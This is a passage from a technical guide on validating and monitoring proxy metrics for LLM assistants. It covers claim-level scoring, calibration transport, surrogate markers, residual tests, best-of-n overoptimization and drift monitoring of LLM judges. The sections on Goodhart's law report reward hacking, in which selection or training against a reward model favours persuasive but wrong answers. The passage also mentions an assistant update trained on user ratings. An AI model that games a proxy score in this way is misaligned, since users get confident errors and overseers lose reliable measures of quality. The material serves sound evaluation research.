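The simplest way to turn claim labels into one label for the response is to take the share of claims that are correct, but this share barely changes when the main answer is wrong. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries, then falsify or remove the most important piece of information in each answer. GPT-4o also rated which claims were vital to the query, regardless of whether they were true. These are the results for questions with a single answer:

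| | Original | Key fact falsified | Key fact removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all claims supported | 82.6% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Share of vital claims supported | 72.8% | 48.7% | 72.2% |
| Responses with any vital claim unsupported | 45.0% | 89.5% | 42.2% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered the average by only 6 points, because a typical response had about 22 claims. The rule that fails a response for any unsupported vital claim failed 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45.0% of the originals. Some of the originals probably contained real errors, and the reference documents may not have covered every true claim. The rule separated the two versions less well on open-ended requests such as biographies, failing 73.8% of the falsified answers and 52.7% of the originals. Responses to these requests had about 11 vital claims each, compared with 4 for single-answer questions, so even a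 good response had many chances to fail.

None of the three measures detected a missing key fact, so experts still need to judge separately whether the response covers what the user asked.

Another option is to give important claims more weight in the average. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights each claim by how many reference answers mention it. This helps, but a response can still score high even if its main claim is wrong. If that claim counts five times as much as each of 20 others, and the others are all correct, the response scores 80%.

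Average claim accuracy is useful for tracking how reliable an assistant's details are. Knowing whether any important claim is wrong is usually more useful for deciding whether to show someone an answer. The team should rate each claim's importance before checking the facts, so that nobody downgrades a claim after learning that it is false.

The choice of rule also determines which claims experts have to check. A random sample can estimate average accuracy, but it can't show that a response contains no errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate the chance that a random check misses every false claim. For two false claims among *n*, with *b* checked, it is

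(*n* − *b*)(*n* − *b* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If two of a report's 200 claims are false, a random check of 20 claims has an 81% chance of missing both. Suppose the team starts out thinking that the report is equally likely to have no false claims or two. Finding no false claims among the 20 would raise the chance that it has none from 50% to only 55%, and reaching 80% would take 100 checks. The same result from 20 checks is more informative about the average error rate, which it suggests is below about 14%.

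A team that validates a composite score should check every important claim in each labelled response. In Niwa and colleagues' data, about 3 of the 11 claims in a response directly answered the question. Experts could check those three and one of the other eight, chosen at random. For 400 responses, that would take 1,600 checks instead of 4,400. The three important claims would determine the response label. To estimate average claim accuracy as well, the team would count each important claim once and the random one eight times.

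## Testing a proxy on a new model or after optimising for it

Suppose the company in the running example replaces its assistant with a new model and sends it the same mix of questions. It keeps the flag and the old calibration, which counts a pass as 0.805 and a fail as 0.333. The new model writes more polished answers, and 90% of them pass, so the calibrated flag puts its accuracy at 0.90 × 0.805 + 0.10 × 0.333, or 75.8%. In this invented case, experts find something else:

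| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that pass | 82% | 90% |
| Correct among those that pass | 80.5% | 67% |
| Correct among those that fail | 33.3% | 35% |
| Accuracy from the calibrated flag | 72.0% | 75.8% |
| Accuracy from expert labels | 72.0% | 63.8% |

The pass rate rose by 8 points while accuracy fell by 8. The questions and the flag stayed the same, but the new model's mistakes are fluent and confident, so the flag catches only 18% of them, compared with 43% of the old assistant's. Landesberg and Narayan call this transport failure and distinguish it from distribution shift, in which the prompts change. A calibration curve describes one model's responses, and the same score can correspond to a different accuracy for a model with a different style.

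### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A surrogate marker is a measurement that a trial uses in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. The surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves a marker that is correlated with better health but harms patients.

The best-known case involves extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which are associated with a higher risk of death. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, a drug was approved because it reduced these arrhythmias, and later trials linked it to more cardiac deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes one of these trials, CAST, which enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour. Patients who took encainide or flecainide were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% interval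 1.6 to 4.5), and the organisers stopped the trial early.

These invented numbers show how that can happen:

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Regular heartbeat | 10 of 500 die (2%) | 72 of 800 die (9%) |
| Irregular heartbeat | 30 of 500 die (6%) | 28 of 200 die (14%) |
| All patients | 40 of 1,000 die (4%) | 100 of 1,000 die (10%) |

In both groups, patients with a regular heartbeat die less often, and the drug gives more patients a regular heartbeat. Someone who knew only the placebo group's death rates would predict 28 deaths among the treated patients. The treated group has 60 more deaths than the placebo group because the drug also does harm that doesn't show in the heartbeat.

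*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. A better marker must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the marker, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same marker value. The table and the new assistant both meet the first two conditions but not the third. The new assistant fails it because its passing responses are correct less often than the old one's. A high correlation between marker and outcome helps only with the first condition. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) also points out that a strong correlation doesn't make a good surrogate.

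In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider a researcher who has measured both marker and outcome in an old study but only the marker in a new one. Even if the conditions held in the old study, they protect the new one only if the relation between marker and outcome stays the same. Hsiao et al. therefore simulate how far that relation would have to change before the treatment became harmful. For the new assistant, a fairly small change would be enough to remove its apparent advantage, which would disappear if its responses were correct 3.8 points less often at each value of the flag.

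A team with a new model can usually have experts label some of its responses within days, so it can check directly how the proxy relates to correctness. Drug researchers may have to wait years for the outcome their proxy is meant to predict.

### The mean residual test

The residual is the expert label minus the calibrated score, so every response satisfies

expert label = calibrated score + residual

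Averaging both sides over all of the new model's responses gives

accuracy = average calibrated score + average residual

The calibrated scores therefore give the right accuracy exactly when the average residual is zero. This holds however good or bad the judge is. Landesberg and Narayan turn it into a test:

1. Keep the calibration that was fitted to the old model's labels.
2. Draw a random sample of the new model's responses and have experts label them without seeing the scores.
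3. Subtract each calibrated score from its label and average the results.
4. Divide the average by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by the square root of the number of labels. The result is *z*, and a value beyond ±1.96 fails the test at the usual 5% level.

In the running example, the residuals of the calibrated flag have a standard deviation of 0.41. If the company labels 100 of the new assistant's responses and finds an average residual of −0.12, *z* is −0.12 / (0.41/√100), or about −2.9. Chance alone would produce a value that far from zero about once in 300 tests. The new assistant's own residuals would have a slightly larger standard deviation, about 0.47, but *z* would still be −2.5. The 95% interval for the overstatement is 3 to 21 percentage points.

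Landesberg and Narayan fitted their calibration to one of the five systems in their Chatbot Arena experiment, Llama 3.3 70B with a standard prompt, and tested it on the other four. Because they ran four tests, they divided the 5% significance threshold by four. The three ordinary systems passed, including the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The deliberately unhelpful one failed, as the calibrated scores overstated its quality by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

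A system designed to be bad is an easy case, and the reference grades came from GPT-5 instead of experts. The researchers' programming test produced a more realistic failure. When GPT-4o mini judged its own programs, the average residual was −0.065 (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to the judge favouring its own work and advise against letting a model judge itself without such a test.

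A test can fail even when the judge treats the new responses the same way as the old ones. In the earlier example with harder questions, accuracy fell to 50% while the flag's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The old calibration would still estimate accuracy at 68%, giving an average residual of −0.18.

Landesberg and Narayan found this weakness in their own method. In a test on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration sample from its natural level of about 51% to 30% and 70%, and their estimates were off by 14 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues recommend partly because it can handle such shifts, had an average bias of less than 1 point. A team whose new model fails should therefore calculate sensitivity and specificity from the new labels. If both have held steady, Rogan-Gladen may still work.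 It won't work for the polished assistant, because specificity has fallen from 0.43 to 0.18.

### Why passing a small test proves little

The number of labels needed to detect a given shift 80% of the time is

labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / shift)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With a standard deviation of 0.41, detecting a 10-point shift takes about 130 labels, and detecting a 5-point shift takes about 530. Testing four models with the stricter threshold raises the number for a 5-point shift to about 750 labels per model.

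Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 labels per model, but their grades were on a finer scale than yes/no and probably varied less. With yes/no labels like those in the running example, 50 labels would reliably detect only shifts of at least 16 points, and 200 labels only shifts of at least 8. A test with 100 labels has only a 23% chance of detecting a 5-point shift, so most models with a shift that large would pass.

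An interval for the average residual is more informative than a pass result alone. If the average residual in 100 labels is −0.05, the model passes, but the interval runs from −0.13 to +0.03, so the calibrated scores could be overstating accuracy by 13 points. A team that wants positive evidence of a good match can choose a tolerance in advance, say 5 points, and accept the calibration only if the whole interval lies within it. Even with no shift, a model would need about 700 labels to have an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

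The false 8.9-point deficit that Fiedler found on mathematics questions came from a judge that would have passed a similar check, because the interval for the difference in its *J* between the two models (−0.25 to +0.02) includes zero.

Even a large sample can miss errors that cancel between subgroups, as in the earlier example where the scores were 12 points too high for medicine and too low for everything else. Detecting a 12-point error on one topic takes about 90 labels from that topic, so a team may have to sample its most important topics separately.

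When the team uses the score to choose between responses, nearly all the responses it chooses will have high scores. So if it also checks the residuals within bands of the score, the top band matters most.

### Goodhart's law and best-of-*n* selection

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Best-of-*n* selection is a simple setting for observing this, because the model itself doesn't change. The model writes *n* responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

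Some of the gap between score and quality is unavoidable. Suppose that each response's score is its quality plus random noise, and that quality and noise have independent normal distributions with the same variance. Gao and colleagues show that the expected quality of a response is then

average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

Here the fraction is one half, so half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 4 responses is 1.46 above average in score and 0.73 above average in quality. The best of 100 is 3.55 above average in score and 1.77 above average in quality. Quality keeps rising, but the gap between score and quality more than doubles.

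Quality can fall if a few bad responses get the very highest scores. Suppose that 72% of an assistant's responses are correct, 26% are plainly wrong and 2% are wrong but extremely persuasive. The score ranks persuasive errors first, correct responses next and plain errors last. If every question has this mix, the results are as follows:

| Candidates per question | 1 | 3 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
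| System returns a persuasive error | 2% | 6% | 28% | 73% |
| System returns a correct response | 72% | 92% | 72% | 27% |

The score has an AUROC of 0.93, much better than most proxies in the earlier sections. Using it to choose from three candidates works very well, but with 16 candidates it does no better than choosing at random, and with 64 it does much worse. The average score of the chosen response rises as the number of candidates grows.

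Isotonic calibration wouldn't reveal the problem, because it assumes accuracy never falls as the score rises. It would merge the persuasive errors with the correct responses and give both a calibrated score of 0.97. With 16 candidates, the company would expect 97% accuracy and get 72%. A residual test on the unselected candidates would give an average residual of zero, so the team has to run the test on the responses the system returns.

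Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a general formula for the effect. Let *Q*(*u*) be the share of correct responses at rank *u*, where *u* runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Then

accuracy with *n* candidates = ∫ *Q*(*u*) × *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) d*u*, from 0 to 1

As *n* grows, the weight *n* × *u*^(*n*−1) moves towards the top ranks. With 64 candidates, almost half of it falls on the top 1% of scores, where a random sample of 400 labelled responses has only about four. The formula also implies that accuracy can fall only if *Q* decreases somewhere, which it never does under the noise model above. If the noise instead produces extreme values often enough, very high scores eventually carry almost no information about quality, and the accuracy of best-of-*n* falls back to that of a random choice.

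### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Human labels were too expensive, so a large reward model (a model trained to predict which response people would prefer) stood in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences and used them as proxies to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses. As *n* grew, the large model's score for the chosen response first rose and then fell. The gain followed the formula

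gain = *d* × (*α* − *β* × *d*)

where *d* is the square root of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, a measure of how far selection moves the responses from what the model normally writes. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The fitted values of *α* and *β* depended on the proxy, and larger proxies and more preference data generally gave better results. Training the model on the proxy by reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Because normally distributed noise can't produce a fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must contribute.

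Recent studies that measured actual correctness have found more mixed results. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems rose and then fell. Gui and colleagues tested other reward models on the same problems and found no significant fall with up to 256 candidates. They then analysed a public collection from 2024 with 13 reward models, five tasks and 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average.

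The six exceptions were all on Python programming problems. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and the loss reached 8 to 17 points by 32 candidates. Picking the highest-scoring candidate was enough to cause these drops, even though nobody had trained a model against the scores.

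Gui and colleagues also tested capping the number of candidates wherever the top scores looked unreliable. They chose the best cap using half of the labelled data and measured its effect on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with always using 32 candidates. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a cap would help almost as well as the check on the top scores did (AUROC 0.97 versus 0.98). Teams that have already measured how well their score ranks responses to the same prompt can therefore use that result as an early warning.

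*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point beyond which more selection lowers true quality the hacking threshold. Training the proxy on more data can raise the peak in true quality, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 8,192 candidates. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it grew exactly that way, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the gain by only 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns clearly diminish.

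Training on a proxy can do more damage than selection because it changes what the model writes. A persuasive error that appeared in 2% of responses before training may become common afterwards, and the team can't detect this with labels collected before training. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had a further problem because OpenAI used user ratings both to train the model and to test it. Trying 20 prompts and keeping the one with the highest average score is also a form of best-of-*n*, in which the team selects among versions of an assistant instead of single responses. In all these cases, the team needs new expert labels for the version it has chosen.

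### What to do after a failed test

If a new model fails the residual test, the team can recalibrate the score, stop reporting an accuracy level, or drop the proxy for that model. The choice depends mainly on whether the score still separates the new model's correct responses from its wrong ones.

The flag barely separates correct from incorrect responses for the polished assistant. Its AUROC has fallen from 0.67 to 0.56, and its squared correlation with the labels has fallen from 0.163 to 0.04. A new calibration would map a pass to 0.67 and a fail to 0.35. This would be accurate but save only about 4% of the labels, so the company should drop the flag for this assistant and estimate accuracy from labels alone.

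Recalibration makes sense when the score still ranks responses well but a given score now corresponds to a different level of correctness. The team can reuse the labels from the failed test to fit the new calibration curve, though it will probably need a few hundred labels in total. It then has to repeat the residual test on labels it didn't use to fit the curve.

A quicker fix is to add the average residual, −12 points for the polished assistant, to the old estimate, which gives 75.8 − 12 = 63.8%. Landesberg and Narayan advise against doing this by default, because it corrects only the average and leaves the individual scores wrong. The result is still a sound estimate of overall accuracy, since the method is prediction-powered inference again. With 100 labels, though, its margin of error is 9.3 points, almost the same as the 9.4 points from using the labels alone.

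When a team can't afford enough new labels, it should report no accuracy level. Landesberg and Narayan reported none for the deliberately unhelpful system but still ranked it last, because they judged that the bias hadn't changed its rank. The polished assistant can't be ranked this way, because its apparent 3.8-point lead over the old assistant is smaller than the estimated overstatement of 12 points, and the correction reverses the order. The researchers also withhold a level when more than 5% of a new model's scores lie outside the range of the labelled scores, where an isotonic curve is flat. A team can check this before paying for any new labels.

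Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than trying several corrections and reporting the one that looks best. Here, that means replacing the 75.8% figure with a less satisfying but true conclusion: "The new assistant passes more often, but we don't know whether it is more accurate."

If optimising the score caused the failure, a new calibration won't last while the optimisation continues. A team that uses best-of-*n* can reduce the number of candidates until further reductions stop improving accuracy on fresh labels. A team that trains on the score should change the training signal and keep its expert labels out of training so that it can still test the result with them.

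## Monitoring a proxy after deployment

Suppose the pass rate of the company's flag in the running example drops from 80% to 75% one week. The assistant may be giving worse answers, users may be asking harder questions, the LLM judge that feeds the composite score may have changed, or the flag may now relate differently to correctness. All four are kinds of drift, or change over time, and they need different responses. For example, rolling back the assistant won't help if the judge has changed.

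| What changed | Example | What the team can see without new expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | More users ask about tax | A new mix of topics, but not how well the assistant handles it |
| Answers | A model update makes the assistant less accurate | A lower pass rate, if the flag catches the new errors |
| Judge | The provider replaces the model behind the judge | Different scores for the same saved responses |
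| Relation between proxy and correctness | Wrong answers become more polished | Nothing reliable |

A team can also send the assistant the same test questions every week, so that changes in what users ask don't affect the result.

The pass rate on the dashboard may stay the same even when the relation between proxy and correctness changes. In the labelled sample, 72% of responses are correct and 82% pass. If accuracy fell to 62% while the share of wrong responses that pass rose from 57% to 66%, the pass rate would still be 82%, and the fall in accuracy would be detectable only with new expert labels.

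Few monitoring tools check whether a proxy still tracks correctness. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, and their nearest category is concept drift, a change in the relation between a model's inputs and the correct outcome. Only two sources reported monitoring it, although changes in inputs and outputs were among the most commonly monitored things. A likely reason is that correct labels can arrive late or never, a problem 15 sources mention.

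### When the judge changes

A team that uses another company's model as its judge may not know when the model changes. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays and compared five pairs of older and newer models. The average score shifted in all five pairs, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A school that changed judges between two years could record a 133-point decline even if the essays were equally good. Calibrating both judges against human scores removed almost all of that false decline.

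Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions of the judge was enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays. Keeping the judge on a fixed version helps, but only while the provider offers that version. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable during the study.

Some changes in a judge's scores are harder to correct than a shift in the average. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that after the judge moved from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of its scores were identical. Adding or subtracting a constant can't restore the lost distinctions between responses. A newer judge also isn't necessarily better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no robust improvement between successive MiniMax releases from M2 to M2.7.

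### Repeated tests and e-processes

If nothing changes for a year, a team that runs 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm. Testing more often raises that chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a common way of monitoring a judge, which is to repeat the test on a rolling window after every new observation. This method raised false alarms in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

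If the team knows how many tests it will run, it can divide the 5% by that number. A more flexible option is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit no matter when or how often the team checks it.

It works like a series of bets. Suppose the company wants an alarm if accuracy falls below 72%, and particularly wants to catch a fall to 60%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each new expert label before seeing it:

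- If the response is wrong, multiply the stake by 0.40/0.28, or 1.43.
- If the response is correct, multiply it by 0.60/0.72, or 0.83.

Each label's multiplier is the chance of that label at 60% accuracy divided by its chance at 72%. If accuracy is 72%, the multiplier averages 0.28 × 1.43 + 0.72 × 0.83 = 1, so the bet is fair. At higher accuracy, the bet loses money on average.

| Expert label | Start | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
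|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 1 | 1.43 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 2.43 | 2.02 |

The company raises an alarm if the stake ever reaches 20. If accuracy is still at least 72%, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. This is because a fair game can't raise the average stake above its starting value of 1. If many companies played and stopped on reaching 20, and more than 1 in 20 of them got there, their average stake would be above 1. If accuracy is 60%, the stake reaches 20 after about 90 labels.

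This simple version is slow to detect a fall in accuracy that begins late. After 400 labels at 72% accuracy, the stake would typically be only a few millionths, and a fall to 60% would then take about 470 labels to detect. One remedy is to divide the initial stake into 52 parts and start a new bet with one part each week. The total still starts at 1 and every bet is fair, so the 5% limit holds for the whole year. A fall to 60% would then take about 200 labels to detect, whenever it began.

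The 72% is also only an estimate. If true accuracy had been 69% from the start, the e-process could eventually raise an alarm even though accuracy had not changed. To detect a change, the company could set the fair odds at 67.6%, the lower end of its confidence interval. Detecting a fall to 60% with a single bet would then take about 235 labels instead of 90.

Adding proxy labels to true labels can slightly speed up the detection of harmful shifts. Zhang, Cai and colleagues combined prediction-powered inference (PPI) with a method that allows continuous checking (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, 2026). At each step, their monitor received one response with a true label and 15 with only a proxy label. In a question-answering test, harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the permitted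 level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using the true labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with a label-free monitor on images that gradually became noisier. The label-free monitor never raised an alarm. Such monitors rely on assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, which are hard to check without labels.

### Telling a changed judge from a worse assistant

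Li's method uses two monitors to tell whether the assistant or the judge has changed. In the main monitor, a cheap LLM judge scores every response, and a stronger judge scores a sample to correct the cheap judge's scores, as in PPI. Each combination of topic and quality criterion has its own e-process, which measures the evidence that the stronger judge's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen more than 0.05 below its earlier level. With six topics, five criteria and a 10% limit on false alarms, an e-process has to reach 300 to raise an alarm.

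The separate bets help when quality falls in only one topic and the cheap judge misses it. In a test of one such mild fall, a monitor that pooled the topics never detected it. The stratified monitor detected it in half of runs when the strong judge scored 20% of responses, and in 72% of runs when the strong judge scored 30%.

This monitor uses the strong LLM judge as the reference, so even a correct alarm about the assistant means only that that judge now gives lower scores, and experts might disagree with those scores.

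The second monitor uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of responses with human ratings. Li used 200 anchors and had the current strong judge re-score one of them, chosen at random, after every five new responses. For each anchor, the gap between judge and human is

*g* = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A bet that the judge has become harsher then multiplies its stake by

1 + *λ* × (average *g* at the start − new *g*)

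Here *λ* is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier anchors. If *g* averaged 0.50 at the start and the new value is 0.40, a bet with *λ* = 1 grows by 10%. A matching bet in the other direction gains when the judge becomes more lenient. With two directions and five criteria, the alarm threshold is 100.

Li combines the two monitors with a simple rule:

- Blame the judge if the anchors raise an alarm, either alone, before the main monitor, or within a set number of responses after it.
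- Blame the system, here the assistant, if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors don't raise one within that window.
- Otherwise, report no change.

The anchors are fixed responses, so the assistant can't affect them. If only the assistant gets worse, the rule therefore wrongly attributes the change to the judge at most 10% of the time. Attributing a change in the judge to the assistant is harder to prevent, because a harsher judge also lowers the scores in the main monitor, which may raise an alarm long before the anchors do. Scoring anchors more often or using a longer window makes this mistake less likely.

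Li tested the rule on simulated streams of 1,200 responses, with a change after the first 300. The responses came from one dataset of assistant answers and one of summaries. One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient on most criteria. The other kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt. In both cases, Li used real scores from the changed judge.

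| | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient model: runs that blame the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay, in responses | 498 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 50: runs that blame the judge | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, window of 300: runs that blame the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Median delay, in responses | 370 | 205 |

(For the summaries, Li's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover only 120 runs.)

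The assistant was not blamed in any run with the more lenient model, partly because the main monitor detects only falling scores. The stricter prompt is therefore the harder test. In half of the stricter-prompt runs, the assistant also got worse, and Li still counts blaming the judge as correct in those runs. A team that finds the judge at fault therefore still has to check the assistant.

The rule can be misleading when there are too few anchors. Li also lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 in a test with only 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 responses. The rule wrongly attributed the drop to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers and 58 of 60 on the summaries.

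The main set-up costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every response. Of that 0.64, the cheap judge accounts for about 0.125, the strong judge's sample for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. A cheaper version costs 0.21 times as much as full scoring but misses most drops in the assistant's quality. Neither figure includes the cost of human labels, which both datasets already had. At the rates Niwa and colleagues paid, checking every claim in 200 anchors once would cost about $5,500.

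Li's simulations reuse saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores may vary between calls, so a team should score each anchor several times at the start to get a reliable baseline.

### What anchors can't detect

The human ratings never change, so they cancel out when the team compares the average gap between them and the judge's scores before and after the judge changes. The team could detect the same shift by comparing the new scores with saved ones. The human ratings are still useful for checking whether the new judge agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

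Li's monitor also tracks only averages, so it can miss changes that cancel out. On the assistant answers, switching the judge to Gemini 3.5 Flash moved the average correctness score by 0.008, although the two models gave the same score to only 70% of the answers. The anchors detected the switch through larger shifts on other criteria, such as verbosity. A team that cares about correctness should also track how often the new and old scores match. Li's anchors don't have separate bets for each topic, so the monitor has less power to detect a change in how the judge treats one topic, such as medicine.

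The anchors can't reveal new kinds of mistakes, which is a more serious gap. If the assistant starts making the polished errors described in the previous section, the judge may pass them while scoring the old anchors as before. Only expert labels on new responses can show this. The anchors' labels can also go out of date, for example when a tax rate changes.

### Weekly relabelling at Netflix

In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), Kong, Tan and colleagues describe a system that checks short messages explaining why Netflix recommends a title. During a five-week trial, LLM judges assessed hundreds of thousands of messages a week. People relabelled about 300 of these each week, with at least three raters per message. The sample had the same mix each week of messages that passed without revision, passed after revision or never passed, and it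 favoured newer titles.

Kong and colleagues compare the judge and each rater with the majority label. They raise an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater on any of their agreement measures. For example, if three raters score 86%, 90% and 94%, the average is 90%, the standard deviation is 4 points and the limit is 82%. The limit drops when raters disagree more, so a week of hard-to-rate responses is less likely to trigger an alert.

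Unclear guidelines also make raters disagree, and that disagreement could hide a real decline in the judge's performance. A standard deviation from only three raters is very imprecise. The judge never fell below the limit during the trial, so the automatic re-tuning that an alert should trigger hasn't been tested in live use.

The weekly review was still useful because raters noticed problems that did not show up in the agreement measures. For instance, some comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared tags even though the shows had very different cultural contexts. When such problems recur, Netflix's writing experts revise the guidelines and re-tune the judge.

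### A monitoring schedule

For the company in the running example, a year of monitoring could look like this:

| Check | How often | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, topic mix, length and refusals | Daily | Unusually large change | Look for a cause, but don't report a change in accuracy yet |
| The LLM judge re-scores 200 anchors | Weekly, and before any planned change of judge | Average change of more than 3.3 standard errors | Recalibrate the composite score |
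| Experts label 50 random responses | Weekly | Combined stake reaches 20 | Treat the fall in accuracy as real and look for its cause |
| Experts label 20 extra medical responses | Weekly | Separate combined stake reaches 20 | Restrict medical answers until experts have reviewed the problem |
| Average residual of the latest 400 random labels | Every eight weeks | More than 5.4 points from zero | Recalibrate, or drop the flag if it no longer separates right from wrong |

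The anchor and residual thresholds account for repeated testing over the year. Each of the last four checks has at most about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, so together they could raise a false alarm in up to about 20% of years. At Niwa and colleagues' rates, the 70 weekly expert labels would cost about $1,900.

With 50 random labels a week, a fall in overall accuracy from 72% to 60% would take about four weeks to detect. A similar fall in medicine alone would take about ten weeks to detect with 20 labels a week. If that is too slow, the company needs more medical labels. It should leave the extra ones out of the random stream's e-process, or medicine would count too heavily.

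When the judge changes, the company can often recalibrate without new expert labels. It can have the new judge score the 400 responses that experts have already labelled, then refit the composite score and its calibration. It should keep the newest weekly labels out of the refit and use them to check whether the new calibration works on current responses.

After a residual alarm or a failed test on a new model, the company should recalculate sensitivity and specificity before concluding that the flag has got worse. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking new alarm thresholds on data from a later period and reviewing some cases that raised no alarm as well as those that did.

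Every three months, the company should replace anchors whose labels are outdated and add recent responses, including examples of any new kinds of error. For a few weeks afterward, the judge should score both the old and new sets so that a change in the anchors isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.
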